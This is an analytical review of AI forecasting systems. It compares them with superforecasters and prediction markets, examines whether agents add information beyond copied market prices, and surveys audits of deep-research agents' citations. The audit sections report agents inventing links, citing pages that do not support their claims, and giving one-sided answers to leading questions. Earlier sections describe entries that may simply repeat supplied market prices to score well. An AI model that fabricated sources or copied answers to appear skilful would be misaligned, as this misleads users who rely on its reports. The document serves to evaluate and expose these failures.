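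Good Judgment also objects to the questions. A computer can answer many dataset questions well by finding the historical frequency, and developers now know the templates, which the superforecasters did not know in 2024. Some market questions are similar, and the institute's examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients, however, ask about unusual political events and emerging risks for which data are scarce. FutureEval's spring results fit this view, since the bots did better than the Pros on questions about quantities and worse on yes-or-no questions, but the samples are too small to settle it.

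Good Judgment offers interest-rate decisions as an example of human judgment. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's decisions, and in September 2025 the system's forecast of a rate cut fell below 90% for a time. Good Judgment's superforecasters stayed at 100%, and the Fed did cut rates. But one correct forecast of a likely event is weak evidence of skill, especially when Good Judgment chose the example. A forecast of 100% also makes no allowance for the chance that the Fed would not cut.

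Another objection is that many AI systems enter, so one may come out ahead by luck. Some superforecasters made this point in the February survey, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Suppose 20 entries are each slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has an independent 5% chance of ranking above them. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April, which may be an example of this.

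Luck is a less convincing explanation for the July results, in which 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. But entries that use similar models tend to succeed together, so these 17 are much weaker evidence than 17 independent successes. The preliminary leaderboard also covers only dataset questions. The objection that the best of many entries may have been lucky applies to a single Cup win, but not to FutureEval's near-tie, because FutureEval chooses its bot team on separate questions.

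Good Judgment adds that some entries may repeat the market prices supplied with the questions. *The copier line*, a reanalysis from August 2026, found no entry that demonstrably beat those prices.

Companies on both sides of this comparison have a commercial interest in the result. Good Judgment owns the trademark "Superforecaster" and would lose business if a cheap program did the same work, though it is also building AI forecasting tools. FutureSearch, Preseen, Mantic and Cassi sell or develop AI forecasting systems and benefit from claims that AI matches the best human forecasters. Metaculus sells the services of its Pro forecasters and also runs tournaments for bots, so it could gain from either result. These interests are a reason to prefer contests with rules fixed in advance and forecasts that anyone can score.

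### How much better could a forecaster be?

AI systems might soon become much better forecasters than people, as they became much better at chess, or they might stop improving near the human level because the future is too uncertain. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software. They argue that some events involve so much chance that nobody can predict them well, and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

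Such a limit would set a minimum expected Brier score. If events really have a 70% chance, no forecaster can expect a score better than 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. But events that all look like 70% to other forecasters may differ in ways that someone with better information can see. Suppose half of them really have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who can tell which is which can expect an average score of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. Good calibration at 70% therefore does not prove that the remaining uncertainty is irreducible, and the disagreement is over how many such differences remain to be found.

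Daniel Reeves supports the idea of a low limit on forecasting accuracy with a study he co-wrote in 2010. In it, prediction markets' errors were only about 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's for American football, and about 6% smaller for cinema takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, so even a much better forecaster would gain little. The markets' Brier score in the study was about 0.04 better than answering 50% to everything. On Metaculus, which has many political questions, the Pros are about 0.13 better than the base rate. Politics therefore seems more predictable than sport, though this does not show how much further anyone could improve.

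Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. He tries to estimate how high AI could score on a scale where the best AI systems now score 30, professional forecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores about 100. He gets limits of 56, 65 and 85 from three analogies, one of which is the advantage of chess programs over grandmasters. If a good market gave a 50% chance to an event that will happen, forecasters at these levels would give it 54%, 56% and 62% on average. Alexander calls some of the arithmetic guesswork, so the estimates are mainly useful for showing that a large lead on a leaderboard could mean a small change in a typical forecast.

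The evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it would also fit if AI systems had only just reached the human level and were still improving. The prediction would be wrong if an AI system clearly beat a team of trained people, equipped with ordinary software, on several hundred live geopolitical questions. Given the variation in FutureEval's spring season, it would take about 650 questions to reliably detect a lead of two points and about 100 to detect a lead of five. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much to allow for people's poor calibration, so a fair test would recalibrate the human forecasts before comparing them with the AI system's. The prediction would gain support if AI systems stayed level with the Pros through several more generations of models.

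### Short questions and specialised systems

Almost all the questions in these comparisons resolved within months. FutureEval's spring questions opened between January and April 2026 and resolved by May. ForecastBench's questions look from one week to ten years ahead, but the superforecasters answered theirs in 2024, so nobody can score the longest ones yet. None of these contests has tested people or AI systems over the 14 years that the forecast about colds covers.

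The systems that match the Pros are also mostly specialised scaffolds, not the deep-research products most people use. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run different models with the same short prompt and a summary of the news. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these came second out of 96 bots. In spring 2026, the best came 18th out of 173, the first time none had reached the top ten. Part of the difference may come from the models, since the best Metaculus bot used GPT-5.1 while nine of the ten leading outside developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that ordinary commercial models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

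Deep-research products can still contribute to a good forecast. GreeneiBot2 won the spring bot tournament. Its developer says it collects material from sources including Perplexity's and AskNews's deep-research services, then makes several forecasts and combines them. A person who asks one of those services directly gets the research without these later steps.

Users also ask conditional questions, which the contests rarely include. The philanthropists who want to prevent colds, for example, need to know how much their project would change the odds, so they must compare a forecast with the project to one without it. About a year before Alexander's November post, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected AI to improve on them gradually as models get better. They would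 not guess whether AI was better or worse at them than an average smart person, but thought it was still worse than top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

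## Do the agents know anything the market price does not?

A market price is hard to beat because anyone who knows it is wrong can make money by correcting it. Alur and colleagues give the example of a market on whether xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of 2025. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that it would be released just after 4 July, and the price rose to between 95% and 99%. An agent that read the announcement a day later could forecast 97% and be right, but the price already reflected that news.

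A price is also easy to copy. An agent may find one while searching the web, and ForecastBench supplies prices with its market questions. An agent that repeats an accurate price gets a good Brier score, but the user could have read the same number on the market's website.

### How much a copied price is worth

Alur and colleagues measured how seeing the market price affected forecast accuracy on 76 ForecastBench market questions. The table gives Brier scores. The price alone scored 0.096.

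| Forecaster | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agent with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price helped both forecasters. But the model without search would have done better to repeat the price than to adjust it.

*The copier line* found the same pattern in a much larger sample. It uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models, which have no search tools, typically scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Simply submitting that price would have scored 70.9.

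Some entrants submit forecasts very close to the market price. One anonymous entry in the top 30 had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. This does not prove copying, because about half the prices are within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecast will be close to the price.

### A test for added information

To test whether an agent adds information, researchers take resolved questions and fit a formula that combines the market price m with the agent's forecast a:

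ln(q/(1 − q)) = c + β × ln(m/(1 − m)) + γ × ln(a/(1 − a))

Here q is the combined probability, and the researchers choose the c, β and γ that best fit the outcomes. If the agent adds no information beyond the price, γ should be close to zero. But when an agent's forecasts closely follow the price, the estimates of β and γ are unreliable, because many pairs of values fit almost equally well.

A safer measure is how much the average logarithmic score, in nats, improves when the formula includes the agent's forecast as well as the price. A gain of 0.09 nats means the combined forecast typically gives the actual outcome about 9% more probability than the price alone does, for example 55% instead of 50%. A gain of 0.001 nats means 0.1% more.

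An agent can be less accurate than the market and still add information. Suppose two events have real chances of 80% and 40%. The last column of the table gives the average squared difference between each forecaster's probabilities and the real chances, which is how much these errors add to the expected Brier score.

| Forecast | Event 1 | Event 2 | Added to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 80% | 60% | 0.020 |
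| Agent A | 50% | 40% | 0.045 |
| Average of market and A | 65% | 50% | 0.016 |
| Agent B | 50% | 60% | 0.065 |
| Average of market and B | 65% | 60% | 0.031 |

Agent A does worse than the market overall, but averaging the two improves on the market because agent A is right about event 2, where the market is wrong. The best mixture would give agent A a weight of about 31%. Agent B makes the same mistake as the market on event 2 and another on event 1, so giving it any weight makes the forecast worse.

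The equally weighted average of the agent's and the market's forecasts has a better Brier score than the market alone if the agent's score is worse than the market's by less than half the average squared difference between their forecasts. An agent that often disagrees with the market can therefore be useful even if it is somewhat less accurate.

### The AIA Forecaster

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster is the best-documented case of an agent that was less accurate than the market on its own but seemed to improve on it when the two forecasts were combined. Alur and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of the system on 498 ForecastBench questions. When ten forecasts were averaged, letting the model choose its own searches improved the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140. The supervisor agent improved it to 0.1125, and Platt scaling brought the final score to 0.1076.

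The system's narrow lead over the superforecasters, who scored 0.1110, could easily be luck (p = 0.15). On an updated set of 602 questions, the system scored 0.1099 and the superforecasters 0.1152 (p = 0.09). The system stayed slightly ahead even when the researchers applied the most favorable correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, so Platt scaling does not explain the result.

The AIA Forecaster did worse on busier markets. Alur and colleagues collected 322 markets on politics, economics and AI that resolved in April and May 2025, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. They asked for forecasts as of five dates while each market was open, for a total of 1,610 questions. The market scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126, where lower is better. The best mixture of the two gave the AIA Forecaster a weight of 33%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%, and scored 0.106, better than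 the market alone.

Leakage might explain this gain. It affected about 1.65% of the system's search results. When Alur and colleagues removed every suspicious forecast from a ForecastBench test, the score barely changed, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But in a sample they checked by hand, their automatic detector had missed 9 of 25 leaks. The gain over the market is also small. If the system had found the outcomes of about 8% of the questions and repeated the market price on the rest, averaging its forecasts with the price, with a one-third weight on the forecasts, would have produced the whole improvement.

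In another of their tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108 on the same 1,610 questions, apparently beating the market. The researchers rejected the result after finding that 17% of its searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

The live test avoids this problem but is very small. In August 2025 the team ran the system on open markets without showing it the prices, and 64 of those markets had closed by 26 August. The system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than always answering 50%.

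For 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, Alur and colleagues instead measured the distance from the market price. The typical gap was about 23 percentage points with search and 30 without. They treat the smaller gap as a sign of better forecasting, which is reasonable for comparing the two versions. But this measure cannot show whether the forecasts add information to the market price, because copying the price would earn the best possible score.

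### The 527 entrants

In August 2026, *The copier line* compared the market with 527 ForecastBench entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of them scored significantly worse than the market and none scored significantly better.

Two entries beat the market before the correction. Cassi's system had a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.017 better (p = 0.017). Luck alone would produce about two such results. According to the analysis, these two deserve separate attention because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is a good reason to consider the superforecasters separately, since they were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is a weaker reason for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it already topped the same leaderboard.

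The test also puts entrants at a disadvantage. They received a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but the benchmark compares them with the price on the due date. The older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077, so an entrant that copied the price it was given would usually score worse than the market. Even compared with the older price, 75% of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better.

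### Almost nothing, or better than the crowd?

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a June preprint from Vaticinus Research, measures how much information forecasts add to the market price, rather than how accurate they are. It covers 370,972 forecasts by models from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family, taken from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. On average, the models added about 0.001 nats, and newer models added no more than older ones.

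This calculation needs a correction because adding any forecast to the formula improves its fit to past outcomes. Even random numbers improve the fit by an average of 1/(2N) nats, where N is the number of questions. With 250 questions, that is 0.002 nats, which is more than the models' whole contribution. Vaticinus Research subtracts this amount. A separate check on questions not used in the fitting also gave a result close to zero.

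By the same measure, 23 superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in July 2024, the only round with published human forecasts. Their advantage over the models does not come from easier questions, because on the 56 questions the superforecasters answered, they added 0.084 nats while the models made the price slightly worse.

Part of the superforecasters' lead over the market may come from fresher news. The preprint appears to use the market price supplied with the questions, which was ten days old when the forecasts were due. It reports Brier scores of 0.131 for the market and 0.087 for the superforecasters' median. *The copier line* uses the price on the due date and reports 0.100 and 0.083 on almost the same questions. The lead falls from 0.044 to 0.017, so more than half of it may reflect news that traders also had by the due date. Most of the models could not search for that news.

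*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Its agent, BLF, keeps a summary of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions, and updates it after each search. The system combines five such runs. In a backtest on 400 ForecastBench questions, BLF was the only one of the four agents compared that significantly beat a simple baseline made from market prices and historical frequencies.

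Most of that win came from questions that have no market. The table separates the two types, using the Brier Index.

| Questions | Baseline forecast | Baseline's score | BLF's lead | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Supplied price | 81.5 | +2.3 | No |
| Dataset | Historical frequency | 58.3 | +4.5 | Yes |
| Overall | Both | 69.9 | +3.4 | Yes |

On market questions, BLF had the price in its prompt. Its lead over the baseline came entirely from one of the two test dates, and it was 0.1 points behind on the other. The baseline again used the older supplied price, so BLF could have gained by finding more recent news. An audit also flagged information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the search results the agent saw.

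The two papers therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Vaticinus Research mainly studied models that could not do their own research and so had little chance of learning something traders did not know. It found a slightly larger contribution from research agents entered by outside teams, about 0.004 nats, but this almost disappeared when it left out the best round. Murphy studied an agent that could search, but did not show that it beat the market on market questions.

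Two other backtests suggest that research helps. Wang and colleagues gave recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 54 questions linked to Polymarket and blocked their access to prediction-market sites. Every model did worse than the market without search, but the leading agents matched it when they could search. The best three were slightly ahead, though 54 questions are too few to establish a lead. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether a speaker will mention a word or phrase. Combining the market price with a model's forecast gave better predictions than the price alone.

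Most likely, agents that do their own research can add a little information beyond the price of a busy market, while plain models add almost nothing. Confirming this would take a live test with many hundreds of questions, using market prices from the moment of each forecast.

### Turning $35 into $2 million

Some developers point to trading profits as evidence. In July 2026 the founder of Preseen told Scott Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to Astral Codex Ten. FutureSearch said its system had beaten the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed both accounts but published no trading records.

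Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the Kalshi profit, although selection is a concern because people whose bots lose money rarely talk about it. If prices are accurate, no strategy gives a trader more than a 1/k chance of ever multiplying an initial stake by k. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies it by about 57,000, so at least 57,000 traders would have to try before we should expect one to succeed by luck. If the story is accurate and the founder added no money along the way, the AI was probably exploiting prices that were wrong.

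The system's profits seem to have come mainly from small, neglected markets, and profiting there is different from forecasting better than a busy market. Alexander suggests that speed matters, because a person may spend hours finding one mispriced market and then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can search hundreds of markets a week. The founder also said that the system could not repeat its success, because it had already taken most of the easy money and similar bots were now competing for the rest.

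Results are less impressive in tests that report every participant. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each lost between 16% and 31%. In a shorter run on Polymarket, they lost 1.1% on average. The models used simple tools and are now old, so a specialised system could do much better.

The results are similar in other markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days, and a later group that traded mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any skill at predicting which way prices would move. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports a stock-market test in which some agents beat a fund that tracks the US market, but a simple rule of following price trends beat every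 agent. The agents earned just as much when they were not given news headlines. Even a full year of trading was not enough to tell most of the models apart.

Profit also depends on more than forecasting. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecasts the same and changed only which bets the agent made, how large they were and how it limited risk. The trading results changed substantially, though the sample was modest.

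Fees can also make an agent lose money when its forecasts are better than the market price, so a trading loss doesn't prove that the agent adds no information. Under the rules in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a trader who accepts an existing offer on Kalshi pays 7% × price × (1 − price) per $1 contract, or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. An agent that correctly puts the chance at 51% would lose money on average by buying at that price, because its expected gain before the fee is only 1 cent.

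### Questions without a good price

Long-range questions about technology often have thin markets or none, partly because traders must wait so long for their money. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if colds halve by 2040 sells for 7 cents, and a trader thinks the real chance is only 5%. The trader can buy the opposite contract for 93 cents and expect to receive 95 cents on average. Over 14 years that is a return of about 0.15% a year, much less than a savings account normally pays. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, few people will bother to correct the price.

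An agent might add more information on questions without a busy market, since there is no accurate price to compete with. Vaticinus Research says its result does not apply to such questions. But the agent also has no good price to copy, so a score earned with prices in the prompt overstates how well it will do. On Alur and colleagues' 76 market questions, the search agent's score of 0.085 without the price is a fairer guide than its 0.075 with the price. Even that score comes from questions that people were already trading, which usually have plenty of news coverage.

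## Citations: does the source exist, and does it say so?

A forecast about colds in 2040 has no market price to compare it with, and its outcome won't be known for years, but a reader can check its evidence today. FutureSearch's agent cited 212 sources for its 7% forecast. Audits of similar agents have found that most cited pages exist and are on topic, but that many do not support the specific claim they are cited for.

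### Four ways a citation can fail

The crudest failure is an invented source, such as a web address that never led anywhere or a paper that nobody wrote. A dead link to a page that once existed is less serious. A working link may also lead to a page about something else. The hardest failure to notice is a page on the right subject that neither states nor implies the claim. For example, the page might give a different figure or describe a plan that the agent reports as completed.

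| Failure | What detects it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The link fails and no archive has a copy, or the title and authors match no real work | Following an identifier that belongs to a real work |
| Dead link | The link fails but an archive has a copy | Searching for the title alone |
| Page off the topic | Comparing the subject of the page with the claim | Testing whether the link works |
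| Page does not support the claim | Looking for the specific claim on the page | Testing the link or comparing subjects |

Researchers separate invented links from dead ones with a program that requests each page. If the request fails, the program looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A saved copy means the page once existed, and the lack of one suggests the agent made up the address. Detecting the other two failures requires a person or a language model to read the page.

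An existence check can also approve a partly invented source. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes references that combine details of real works into one that does not exist. One gave the correct identifier of a real paper, Self-Refine, with an invented author list and extra words in the title. A program that follows the identifier finds a real paper and reports no problem.

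Existence checks also miss sources that are real but off-topic. *BizSage* (2026) reports that, in a test on writing literature surveys, a research agent called InternAgent-1.5 invented only five references, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. BizSage is a rival system, so its developers had an interest in finding such faults.

### Invented and dead links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) is the largest audit of links. It checked about 23,000 links in stored answers from ten systems to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep-research agents, and eight were ordinary models with web search.

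The two agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the search models. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the combined figure mostly reflects its rate.

| System | Links | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google deep research (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
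| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Google's agent invented links almost three times as often as the same model with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent invented them less often than any of the four OpenAI search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect either system. A typical Google report had 113 links, about 15 of them invented. A typical OpenAI report had 41, with one or two invented and about three dead.

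The researchers call their figures for invented links lower bounds, but some errors raise them. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page that disappeared without a saved copy counts as invented. Some links may also have worked when the agents wrote their reports. Other errors lower the figures, because some websites show their home page for a made-up address, and the program would count that link as working.

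Medicine was a weak area in a separate test of three search models across 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed 17.4% of the time on medical questions and 4.0% on mathematical ones.

These failures are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers. The share of failing links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. The tool also checks only whether a page loads, so a model could replace a broken link with a working one that does not support the claim.

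Medical writers have reported much higher rates of fabrication. *Deep Research Agents*, a March 2026 viewpoint by Wong, Ong and colleagues in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, reports that 47–50% of references from Google's and Perplexity's agents had fake authors or titles. The figure comes from a 2025 test in which Keplinger and colleagues asked five agents for a literature review on dermatology. OpenAI's agent did better in that test. About 95% of its references were identifiable and about 70% were correct in every detail, but more than half of its cited statements were at least slightly inaccurate about the source.

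The 47–50% is compatible with the 13.3% that Rao and colleagues found for Google's agent, because a reference with a working link but invented authors fails the dermatology test and passes the link test. The higher figure also comes from a single task. Wong and colleagues write that the latest models have largely solved the problem of blatantly fabricated references. They had OpenAI's agent compile a table of biomarkers for cancer immunotherapy, checked every citation against the original paper, and found no errors.

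### Real pages that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, compared all these failures across 14 models. They gave each model web search and instructions to write cited reports. A program paired each sentence with its link and fetched the page. One AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and another whether the page supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The table shows six of the models.

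| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported the claims they were cited for only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages could easily overestimate how well the report is sourced.

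The scoring was strict, however. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so if an agent wrote three sentences of background and then one with a link, the linked page had to support all four. Some of the failures may therefore reflect sparse citation rather than misreported sources. The relevance judge received at most 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact-checking judge received the same shortened text, it would have missed facts further down a long page.

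The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper reports, because success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions but possible with 30.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as searches and page visits. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
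|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average drop of about 42%, but this is the average of two falls, of 62 and 22 percentage points. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. Longer research might also lead an agent to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. Some of the percentages probably rest on very few citations, since 78.6%, for example, is what 11 out of 14 would give. The decline for GPT-5.4 is large enough to take seriously, but the exact shape of either curve is uncertain.

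A fact can lose its correct link as it passes through a system. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors in three open-source systems in which an orchestrator manages several research agents. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was citation errors by the orchestrator. The system with a smaller model invented content at every stage. A claim with the wrong link may therefore still be true, and another page the agent read may support it.

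*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) measured both how often cited pages support their statements and how often a statement has no support in any listed source. The researchers put 303 questions to nine public search and deep-research systems through their websites, and the results describe the systems as of 27 August 2025. GPT-5 judged which listed sources supported each statement, including sources that the statement did not cite. For example, if an answer has four statements with one citation each, and two of the cited pages support their statements, citation accuracy is 50%. If a different listed page supports a third statement, only 25% of the statements are unsupported.

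| Deep-research system | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

The text of the paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, which explains why the paper's summary puts the range at 40–80%.

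The figures for unsupported statements look unreliable. The share of statements relevant to the question and the share of relevant statements without support add up to exactly 100% for both GPT-5 (87.5% and 12.5%) and ARI, another You.com product (37.15% and 62.85%), though nothing in the definitions requires this. Perplexity's results are also odd, because its averages imply that about three or four citations per answer supported their statements, yet almost none of the relevant statements had any support. Both could be true only if nearly all the supported statements were irrelevant to the question.

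The one-sidedness results come from 168 debate questions, many of them leading, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. An answer counted as one-sided if it did not include points on both sides. GPT-5's agent gave opposite one-sided answers when the researchers framed the same debate in opposite ways. A user who asks why fusion power will arrive by 2040 may receive only the evidence in favour, and a forecast based on that evidence could be far too high even if every citation is accurate.

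### The limits of AI judges

DeepTRACE required about 80,000 decisions on whether a source supported a statement, too many for people to make, so GPT-5 made them. Two people also made 100 of these decisions by hand, and the correlation between their decisions and GPT-5's was 0.62, which is only moderate. GPT-5 also judged answers from its own agent, which came out best. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their AI fact-checking judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, and they acknowledge that AI judges may favour their own output.

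A judge's errors can also bias an audit. If a share s of claims really has support, and the judge accepts a fraction a of these and wrongly accepts a fraction b of the rest, the audit will report

a × s + b × (1 − s)

Suppose 75% of claims have support, and the judge accepts 80% of the supported claims and 10% of the unsupported ones. The audit will measure support at 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 62.5%. Researchers who know both acceptance rates can correct for this, but a single correlation does not provide them.

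Judges may do badly even on the simpler question of whether a reference exists. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and prompted the models to search online. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56%. It rejected all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

Automated checks can also fail badly. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no source. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text had damaged real identifiers. It had also extracted no citations from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications. In the new audit, an automatic comparison of author names flagged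 only two of the nine references that mixed real and invented details, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries. Although İlter audited survey papers, an audit of agents' reports can go wrong in the same ways.

### How quickly the results go out of date

Rao and colleagues tested agents from 2025, and DeepTRACE describes products from August 2025. The newest models in *Cited but Not Verified* are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these audits covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released by November 2026.

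Invented and dead links have probably become rarer. Onweller and colleagues found that only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, while Rao and colleagues found that 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links failed, though the set-ups differed. Newer models may not support their claims better, however. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% on support, down from 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, down from 59% for GPT-5.2. Newer models might do more research and write more ambitious reports, which could lower their scores. Someone using a current agent should treat its rate of supported claims as unknown and check a sample.

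Checking a small sample of citations gives limited reassurance. If a reader checks ten random citations and all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With 30 citations and no failures, the upper limit falls to about 10%.

### Checking one citation in the forecast about colds

FutureSearch's agent explained its 7% by writing that the evidence for air cleaning was mixed because "a 2025 RCT of germicidal UV found no significant reduction in infections". An RCT is a randomised controlled trial, and germicidal UV is ultraviolet light that kills viruses and bacteria in the air. Astral Codex Ten quotes this explanation without its links, so a reader has to find the trial from the description.

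The trial exists. The description matches *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in July 2025. The full text is online, so a link would work. The trial is also on topic, since it tested whether ultraviolet devices prevented respiratory infections.

Checking whether the trial supports the claim takes longer. In a 110-week study, the researchers installed the devices in four care homes for older people in South Australia. They divided the shared areas of each home into two matched zones and ran the devices in one zone at a time for six weeks, with a two-week break before the zones swapped. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the infection rate with the devices on divided by the rate with them off. This ratio was 0.91 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.09, p = 0.33), an estimated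 reduction of 9%, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

However, the researchers added another analysis after the trial had run much longer than planned. They compared the running totals of infections over time and found 12.2% fewer infections per week with the devices on (p = 0.004). The abstract reports both results and concludes that the devices significantly reduced the total number of infections. An AI judge could find one sentence in the paper that supports the agent's claim and another that contradicts it.

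The main result deserves more weight, because the researchers chose the measure before they saw the data. There were 248 infections with the devices off and 227 with them on. If infections occurred independently, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(248 + 227) ≈ 22, and the difference was 21. Running totals can make a difference look more certain than it is, because each week's total includes the earlier weeks, although Shoubridge and colleagues used a method meant to allow for this. The agent's claim is therefore accurate about the main result but omits a second result that a careful writer would have mentioned.

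### Does the claim affect the probability?

A forecast needs a fifth check, because a true, well-supported claim may not make the event more or less likely. The trial is some evidence against one way of halving respiratory infections. The largest reduction within its interval is 23%, which rules out a halving from these devices as installed.

But the trial provides little evidence about what better devices in more places could do by 2040. The researchers put no devices in residents' bedrooms, and residents and staff could move freely between the zones. The residents were mostly in their eighties or older, and the trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. To count as infected, a resident normally needed a symptom such as a cough and another such as fever or headache, so many mild colds would not have counted. The trial was also only one of the agent's reasons for pessimism.

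*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* offers a way to state how much a claim matters. Its scaffold starts with a base probability, if possible from a quantitative model, and converts it to odds, p/(1 − p). It then gives each further piece of evidence a multiplier, which is

(chance of seeing the evidence if the event will happen) / (chance of seeing it if the event will not happen)

A multiplier below 1 makes the event less likely. The final odds are the base odds times all the multipliers, provided that no two pieces of evidence reflect the same cause. The model still has to estimate each multiplier, so the forecast may be poor. But a reader can see how much each claim changed the odds and recalculate the forecast without that claim.

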